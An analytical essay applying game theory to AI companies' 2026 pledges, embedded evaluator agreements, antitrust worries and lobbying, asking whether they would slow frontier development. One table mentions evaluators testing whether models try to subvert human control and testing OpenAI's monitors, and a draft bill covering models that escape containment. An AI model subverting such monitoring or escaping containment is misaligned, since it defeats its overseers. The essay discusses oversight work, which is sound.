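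According to Lotz, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay on the same day calling for shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. Publishing it did not require OpenAI to stop any training. It would be better evidence of a stag hunt if OpenAI or Google postponed a pretraining run it had already scheduled for December, without having had an incident of its own. If neither does, they may still be in a stag hunt, because a company that expects Anthropic to resume in January has little reason to stop before then.

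## Offers to slow down if others do

A developer that fears pausing alone can offer to slow down if its rivals do the same. This should be easier than committing to a unilateral pause, because the developer does not have to hold back while others race. The leading companies came close to making this offer several times in 2026. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic said in June that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be good if it were possible, and OpenAI published a similar memo the following week. They have not signed an agreement to slow down.

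### What signing would show

A developer that signs an enforced deal to slow down shows that it prefers both sides slowing down (R) to both sides racing (P). This rules out deadlock, but it doesn't distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, because a developer would sign in either game. In chicken (T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 0), the developer's decision depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to give way. If that chance is y, holding out is worth 4y on average and signing is worth 3, so the developer signs unless it is more than 75% sure that the rival will give way.

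A company may prefer mutual restraint (R) to a mutual race (P) for reasons unrelated to safety. Two companies that agreed to train smaller models would both save billions on chips, and they might sign for that reason alone, as a cartel might. Knowing whether they spent the savings on safety work or kept them would help identify their motive.

An offer is also weaker evidence of what a developer prefers if nobody is likely to accept it. Suppose a developer in deadlock values mutual racing at P = 3 and mutual slowdown at R = 2, so it loses 1 if a mutual slowdown goes ahead. If making the offer brings it goodwill worth 0.1, it gains by offering whenever the chance of acceptance is below 10%. The chance may well be that low for an offer that depends on every major government agreeing first.

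The terms a developer asks for are more informative, but still limited as evidence. In principle, a stag hunt player needs only verification, while a player in a prisoner's dilemma also needs penalties. But if the others can resume racing when they catch a cheat, verification itself creates a penalty. Suppose a deal has a year to run, inspectors take a fraction L of the year to detect cheating, and both sides then race. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a developer that cheats at once gets 4L + 2(1 − L), against 3 for keeping the deal, so it gains by cheating only if detection takes more than six months. In a stag hunt, a developer never gains by cheating, however long detection takes.

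A request for penalties is also ambiguous, because a stag hunt player may want penalties for rivals it distrusts. The best evidence would be a developer keeping an unenforced promise when it could have profited by secretly breaking it. Outsiders would rarely learn of this except from evaluators or former employees.

### Aumann's argument

The game theorist Robert Aumann (1990) argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* that promises may not be enough in a stag hunt, even though each side wants to keep a deal that the other is keeping. His example has the payoffs R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0.

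| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose A is cautious and plans to race. It gets 8 if B restrains and 7 if B races, so it wants B to restrain and has a reason to promise restraint itself. A developer that really meant to restrain would make the same promise, so B learns nothing from it. B still needs to be at least 87.5% sure that A will restrain before restraint is worth the risk.

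Aumann's objection depends on T being greater than P. In Rousseau's story, a hunter who goes after a hare catches it whatever the other hunter does, so he gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt stag. But an AI company that keeps racing gains customers if its rival slows down, so the objection applies to AI developers.

The economist Joseph Farrell was more hopeful. He argued that if A expects B to believe the promise, A expects B to slow down, and A's own best choice is then to slow down too. So the disagreement is partly about whether A decides what to do before or after it speaks.

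Laboratory evidence partly supports both views. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) used a stag hunt in which the safe choice paid the same whatever the other player did. Players almost never reached the better outcome without messages. They reached it about half the time when one player could announce a plan, and about nine times in ten when both could.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 2001) compared that kind of game with one like Aumann's. Messages helped less when a player who chose the safe option still wanted the other to take the risk, as Aumann had predicted. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) let one player send a message. The players usually coordinated well if the sender wrote the message before choosing, but much worse if the sender chose first.

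This suggests checking whether a company had already settled its training plans when it made its promise. A promise made after the company has booked the computers deserves less trust than one made while next year's training runs are still undecided and the promise may influence them.

### Asking for the whole schedule

The "strategy method" asks people in advance what they would do in each situation, so researchers don't have to guess at their beliefs. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) used it in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* with 44 participants in groups of four. Each participant had 20 tokens to keep or put into a joint project. A token kept was worth 1 to its owner, while a token in the project paid 0.4 to each member of the group.

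The game is a prisoner's dilemma if payoffs are measured in money. If everyone contributes everything, each gets 32, and if nobody contributes, each gets 20. A lone free rider gets 44 and a lone contributor gets 8. Participants first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table showing what they would give for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The table determined the payment of one randomly chosen member of each group, so careless or dishonest answers could cost money.

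Half of the participants gave more when the others gave more, although most of them gave somewhat less than the others' average. About 30% gave nothing in every case, and another 14% raised their contributions up to a point and then cut them. So half the participants behaved roughly like stag hunt players, even though the cash payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma. An analyst who knew only the cash payoffs would have misjudged them, and could misjudge AI companies in the same way.

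Developers could fill in similar schedules. In this invented example, each of five developers states how many others must slow down before it will.

| Developer | Others who must slow down |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 2 |
| D | 3 |
| E | Never slows |

None of them would go first, so an observer would see five companies racing. But if they all submitted binding schedules to a neutral party on the same day, A, B, C and D would slow down together, because each would have three companies alongside it. The schedules would also separate the stag hunt players from E, though they wouldn't show whether E was in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. (A company could overstate its condition in the hope of getting more from the others. If A, B, C and D each demanded four partners, E's refusal would stop them all.)

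### Promises already in writing

Several companies have published conditions for slowing down or stopping, although few of these have the simple form "we will if you will".

| Promise | Trigger | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A trustworthy rival is close to AGI | OpenAI has never publicly invoked it |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Safeguards cannot keep a model's risk below the company's own limit | Companies have delayed models, but none has announced giving one up for this reason |
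| Anthropic's policy, first version (2023) | Capabilities outrun the required safeguards | Anthropic never announced a pause under it |
| Anthropic's policy, second version (2024) | The same, but safeguards may loosen if a rival lacks them | Anthropic never announced using the exception |
| Anthropic's policy, third version (2026) | Anthropic leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Unclear |

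The most surprising of these offers is in OpenAI's Charter, which is preserved in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

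This is a promise to give way to a rival that is winning, which neither a prisoner's dilemma player nor a stag hunt player would want to do. Taken literally, it means OpenAI prefers S to P, at least near the end of a race against a rival it trusts. But OpenAI decides whether the rival is trustworthy and how close it is to winning. If companies tend to think badly of their competitors, as Zarkesh says Anthropic does, OpenAI may never decide that a rival qualifies. Euronews (2026) found in April that OpenAI's newer principles don't mention stepping aside. They describe the company as a much larger force in the world than it was.

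At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to set limits on acceptable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they could not keep below those limits. The promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, so a company that kept it under pressure would show that it was willing to hold back alone. But each company sets its own limits, and there is no penalty for breaking them. Several signatories missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework, even though this was one of the easiest parts of the promise to check.

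In a report that month on how it was meeting its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that a committee of its board could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. That power covers releases, while the Seoul promise also covers development. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 then allowed the company to loosen its safeguards if a rival lacked them. This led Gary Marcus to tell Fortune (2025) that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone".

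Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has moved the same way. The first version, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safety measures. It allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, added a much broader exception under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then say it had done so and press the US government to regulate. The company never seems to have had to choose whether to pause. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, it had the next level of safeguards ready on the same day.

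The February 2026 revision dropped the promise to stop whenever safeguards fell short. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it both leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

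The promise to match rivals' safety efforts describes what a stag hunt player would do, although a prisoner's dilemma player could make it too. The promise to delay depends on whether Anthropic is ahead, not on what its rivals do with their own models. A company with a six-month lead can spend three months on safety and still be ahead, so it can keep this promise without putting S above P. It can also avoid the delay by deciding that it doesn't lead.

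We can't tell whether Anthropic was applying the new rule when it delayed pretraining its next model, unless it says that it was ahead and the risk was significant. The delay looks like the kind of case the rule was written for, but Amodei presents the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps towards the legislation he wants.

### The letter and the essay

Employees spoke up in July 2026, before their chief executives did in September. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. It describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", meaning the acceleration that would come from automating AI research.

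If the signatories are right about the pressure, their companies rank P above S, which rules out chicken. Wanting the option of a joint slowdown counts against deadlock. It isn't clear from the letter whether a company would race if the others stopped. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which fits a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt equally well. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Such common knowledge would be most useful in a stag hunt, where companies may hold back only because they don't know that others are willing. But the signatories ask the US government to support work on tools for a slowdown, and the letter doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

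Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and training.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

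He committed Anthropic unconditionally only to the first step, verification, and asked governments to make other frontier companies match it. The slowing itself was conditional, because the other two steps depend on rivals and governments. He also said that pacing would not mean halting training. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment research.

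The offer also has an upper limit. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's. If the lead is six months, he might accept a four-month slowdown but would not accept a year-long one. In the third step, he thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Agreement on testing models before release would be harder, and agreement on a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still.

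Three rival leaders endorsed the essay within nine hours.

| Leader | Words on 12 September | What he promised |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | The same access for evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "the direction is correct" | Nothing specific, because the details "need working through" |

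By Aumann's argument, these endorsements are weak evidence of what the companies would do. A leader who intended to race would still like the others to slow down, and could encourage them by agreeing with Amodei. Musk's reply is perhaps the most striking, because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. But Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, so he has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Amodei, whatever he thinks of a slowdown.

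Altman's reply is somewhat better evidence, since he attached an action to it. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also said pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. If those discussions were still open when he spoke, his promise resembles the messages that worked in Charness's experiment. Three days before the essay, OpenAI had also offered to develop voluntary standards with other companies "with or without government support", including standards for when to slow or stop (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). By then the company had halted work on its best models after a security incident, so the speech doesn't show what it would have done without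 the incident.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But refusing wouldn't prove that, because a company in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely want a mutual slowdown and still refuse to go first. His argument has some merit for the first step, which a company can take alone without giving up much.

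### Whether the evaluators got in

Evaluator access is the one September promise specific enough to check, and Anthropic acted on it quickly. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The team has six members and uses company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

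METR's work on Anthropic's speed had started in August, so the company was partly extending an existing arrangement. Anthropic also kept the right to remove confidential information from what METR publishes. It used that right heavily in November, but METR could disclose the removals and which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

OpenAI took 65 days. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

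| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and a test of its monitors | Access to checkpoints and records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
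| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention his pledge. One shortfall is that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can at least tell the public when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the deal, and the group has already used it. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint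 that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too far to reach a conclusion.

So OpenAI has voluntarily kept part of its promise, and it may extend the access later, since it calls this a first phase. But granting evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and a developer in any of the games might do it to reassure the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, like the other agreements, is about how well OpenAI controls its models. None of the four assessments is designed to measure how fast OpenAI is progressing, which a rival would need to know before matching a slowdown. METR's study of Anthropic's rate of progress comes much closer to measuring this.

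Google and Musk's company joined the Accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the promises are voluntary, although the White House was considering giving them legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord doesn't ask anyone to slow down, so signing it doesn't show that a company prefers R to P.

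### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

OpenAI made its most ambitious offer at the end of November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would have to show that their safeguards work before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to this.

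That statement ranks never building superintelligence above building it badly. It does not cover the harder case, in which OpenAI holds back and somebody else builds it badly. OpenAI also argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains. This is the familiar claim that S is low, and the reason for wanting shared rules.

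The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how a company would pass the check. Nobody can trigger or break a commitment until it includes a number. OpenAI has taken a step towards one by publishing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. OpenAI could use such a measure to pledge not to train beyond a certain score before June if Google and Anthropic accept the same limit. If both accepted, OpenAI would have to keep its word or visibly break it.

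### The antitrust obstacle

An innocent explanation for the missing agreement is that signing one might be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to build less capable products could well count as one. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its argument that price competition would endanger public safety.

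Amodei has asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that competitors can hold safety discussions. Governments would have to permit these discussions but not take part in them. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or a new law before working on safety. Both can be right, because a company can admit evaluators, improve its safeguards or pause without its rivals' agreement. A shared limit on the pace of development does require rivals to agree, and that agreement raises a real legal problem.

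The legal risk of such offers became more concrete on 18 September, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Even if the case fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage public offers to slow down if others do. A leader's vague endorsement of a slowdown may therefore reflect legal advice as much as reluctance to commit.

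Legal risk can make a developer appear to be in deadlock even if it prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. In the stag hunt used earlier, R is 4 and P is 2, so a developer would refuse to sign if it put the expected legal cost above 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, where R is 3, a cost above 1 would be enough.

A waiver would therefore be a useful test, because it would lower the legal risk of an agreement without changing the danger of the technology or the gains from winning. If the companies then signed a limit with a number and a date, the law had probably been holding them back. If they still refused, we would have more reason to suspect that they were in deadlock or that each expected the others to cheat. An American waiver alone would not be enough, though, because, as Constantin points out, the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and its nearest substitute, a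 safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, covers only sustainability.

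## Lobbying for binding rules

A law that slowed every company would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with each other. No company would have to stop alone, either. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote Amodei's version of the argument in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

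### Racing today and asking for a law

Suppose two companies are racing, and lawmakers propose a rule that would make both slow down and would punish cheating. The rule would move each company from P to R. With the payoffs used earlier, a company would gain 1 in a prisoner's dilemma (from 2 to 3), gain 2 in a stag hunt (from 2 to 4), and lose 1 in deadlock (from 3 to 2). So a company can sincerely lobby for a limit while training as fast as it can until the limit becomes law.

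Sincere support for such a rule, like signing an enforced deal, is evidence against deadlock but doesn't distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. Those two games differ in whether a company would race if its rivals held back and nobody could punish it for racing, and the law is meant to prevent that situation.

Most of the AI laws that American states have passed would not slow AI development much. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A company in deadlock could support either law to gain goodwill. To learn how a company ranks R and P, we need to know its position on rules that would slow development significantly.

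### Rules that cost rivals more

Economists have also suggested that companies ask for rules in order to raise their competitors' costs. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, if the market price rises by more than its costs do. Suppose a large company charges $10 for a service that costs it $6 to provide. A new rule adds $1 to its costs and $3 to its smaller competitors' costs, and the price rises to $12. If the large company sells as much as before, its profit per sale grows from $4 to $5.

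The same year, the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described the politics of such rules in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they close legal sellers for a day. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in a 2023 essay, casting safety advocates as the Baptists and chief executives who want regulation as the bootleggers.

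A lopsided rule slows its sponsor's rivals more than the sponsor, which moves the sponsor towards T. A company in deadlock (T = 4, P = 3 and R = 2) would oppose an even-handed slowdown but welcome a lopsided one. Support for a rule is therefore evidence against deadlock only if the rule would hold the sponsor back too.

An honest company can look much like a bootlegger, which backs rules for private gain. OpenAI says that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors. A law requiring the same monitoring everywhere would raise its rivals' costs and leave its own unchanged, but it would also mean that OpenAI was no longer restraining itself alone. Lobbying is better evidence of a company's motives when the company asks for limits that go beyond what it already does.

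### Four tests

These explanations suggest four questions to ask about a company that says it wants binding rules:

1. Does the rule bind the company at least as tightly as its rivals?
2. Does the company support the rule when it is behind as well as when it is ahead? A limit on everyone's speed tends to preserve the leader's position.
3. Does it accept penalties and outside checks? Without them, a company could back the rule and then ignore it.
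4. Does it ask for the same things in private as in public? Bootleggers and Baptists agree on the slogan but not on the details. The Baptists, for instance, would also like the police to arrest the bootleggers.

A company in deadlock would struggle to pass all four tests for a rule that limited its own speed. But a company that prefers mutual restraint might also fail one if it distrusts the government that would enforce the rule.

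### The record since 2024

| Date | Company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Opposed California's SB 1047 |
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Told the governor that the amended SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, Google | Asked the White House for federal rules to displace state ones |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws |
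| August 2025 | OpenAI | Asked California to accept federal or European commitments in place of its own requirements |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Published proposals for federal law |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Endorsed mandatory federal rules and four more California bills |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Confirmed a weaker draft bill after a leak |
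| November 2026 | Anthropic | Called for a government power to block training and for a legal speed limit |

SB 1047 came closest to a real restraint. It would have made developers of models costing more than $100 million to train take precautions against catastrophe, and made them liable if they didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Anthropic gave the bill lukewarm support, and only after lawmakers had dropped a planned state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for both changes, so it did poorly on the third test in 2024.

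Amodei explains that caution in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so early laws might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws first, including SB 53, RAISE and a similar law in Illinois. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to regulate AI like aircraft, with compulsory tests and a government power to block unsafe models.

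OpenAI's record is harder to explain as an attempt to protect its lead. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, when it was the clear leader, even though the bill's costs would have weighed more heavily on competitors with less money. Its public and private positions had differed before. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and the next month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act.

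Anthropic has backed rules both when it was behind and when it was ahead. Its sales were much lower than OpenAI's when it endorsed SB 53. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. But Anthropic didn't ask for rules that would slow anybody down until it was ahead. By then the models had also become more dangerous and the public more worried, so we can't say how much its position in the race mattered.

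### Money

Lobbying filings are of limited help. Companies must report what they spend on lobbying Congress and which bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took, so heavy spending is equally consistent with trying to pass a law and trying to block it.

Political donations are stronger evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. If the gift raised the chance of a strong law by one percentage point, it was worth making only if Anthropic valued that law at $2 billion or more. The gift strongly suggests that Anthropic wanted some law, but the $2 billion is not an estimate of R − P, because it covers everything the company hoped to gain, including any harm to rivals.

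Leading the Future, a political committee, is on the other side. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its early backers included Andreessen's venture capital firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores has since complained that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

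Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and the committee says it wants a national framework instead of fifty state ones. Still, he helped fund a campaign against the author of a disclosure law, and about a year later he co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits on how capable AI may become. He may have changed his mind as the models improved. His and the committee's response to a federal bill that sets such limits would be good evidence of whether he did.

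### OpenAI's September statement

OpenAI set out its new position on 9 September 2026, when Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory national rules that depend on what a model can do. He also wrote that if OpenAI could not meet a safety standard without slowing down, safety should come first.

The four California bills he endorsed are a more concrete commitment, but they wouldn't slow OpenAI's training.

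| Bill | What it covers | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Approval of independent organisations that assess AI risks | The assessors, and developers that use them |
| AB 1405 | Registration and independence of AI auditors | The auditors |
| SB 1119 | Protections for children who use companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI |
| AB 1864 | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Companies that make DNA or the machines for it |

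All four bills had already passed the legislature and were waiting for the governor's signature. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not endorsed some of them before, and said it had changed its mind because of recent jumps in capability. Lehane writes that OpenAI has supported SB 53, an earlier law, but he did not endorse it in his August 2025 letter to Newsom, when the legislature was still considering the bill.

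The statement named no federal bill. Lehane wrote only that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint that OpenAI had published in June specified preemption (federal law overriding state law) far more fully than how to measure capabilities, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. A company in deadlock would be happy to see Congress pass preemption and leave the rest for later, but so would a company in a prisoner's dilemma that was tired of dealing with many different state laws.

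### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices in confidence. This gives us an unusual chance to apply the fourth test, because Anthropic had published its own framework in June. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented that framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). However, the draft and the framework differ on several important points.

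| | Anthropic in public, June 2026 | The draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A system rates them and assigns them to companies | They register with the government and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | The government may act on an outside assessment | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| Dangers that justify blocking | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Only the first three |
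| State laws | Congress should override them only with a regime at least as strict | It overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

*Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (The Decoder) explains that the assignment system was meant to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient auditor. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes legal researcher Charlie Bullock's prediction that under the draft, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

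The draft also set strict conditions for blocking a model. The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and had to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of not issuing one. An order would last 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

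Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. That bill set standards for evaluators and made it easier to stop a model. Its July version would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's draft went further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model. Hashim credits the draft with better rules on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

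Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied in a long post. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the post and answers it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

- On state laws, Cimino said that Anthropic wanted only narrow preemption in return for a very strong federal standard. He promised new wording that would leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. Mowshowitz answered that the draft was not a very strong standard.
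- On blocking models, Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace hazards, but also to guard against abuse of the power. Mowshowitz replied that some AI mistakes can't be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.
- On the thresholds, Cimino said that they came from existing California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

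Cimino also said that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see passed, such as the ideas in Amodei's September essay, which were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into law. That is a reasonable excuse for leaving out a speed limit, but it doesn't explain why the draft omitted the system for assigning evaluators, which Anthropic had proposed in June.

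### Fear of the enforcer

In an earlier post that Hashim quotes, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic fears the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it doubts the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. The company had reason for that fear, because export controls had forced it to suspend access to two of its models in June.

Suppose a law would restrain every company if the government enforced it fairly, but with probability *s* the government would enforce it against only one company. That company then gets R with probability 1 − *s* and S with probability *s*. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the company's expected payoff under the law is 3(1 − *s*), which is more than the 2 it gets from mutual racing only if *s* is below a third. In the stag hunt, *s* must be below a half.

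A company could therefore prefer mutual restraint and still want the government to convince a judge first. In that case, the draft is weaker evidence of deadlock than its critics suggest. But fear of the government explains the demand for a court better than it explains the lax rules for evaluators. A company worried about a hostile administration could have proposed strict standards and let an independent body apply them.

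### Amodei's November principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published a much stronger outline, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. It has five parts, and all of them apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or enters internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
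- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- The government would block training or deployment beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security had kept up.

He suggested that the wait last 60 to 90 days. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that federal law should be mainly a floor, that states should be free to go further "in most areas", and that companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm they carelessly cause.

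These proposals do well on the first and third tests. METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI helping with research, so a rule that kept its newest model out of that research would slow the company considerably. If a company trains a significantly better model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep the newest model out of capabilities research for a third to a half of the time. The power to block internal training would also let the government stop Anthropic before it had a new model to sell.

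If the wait applies only to models that are better than anyone else's, it would delay the leader and help the others catch up. The leader would be more likely to keep its lead if the wait applied whenever a company greatly improved on its own last model, because every company would then wait equally often. A law's definition of "significantly more capable" would therefore be good evidence of who had shaped it.

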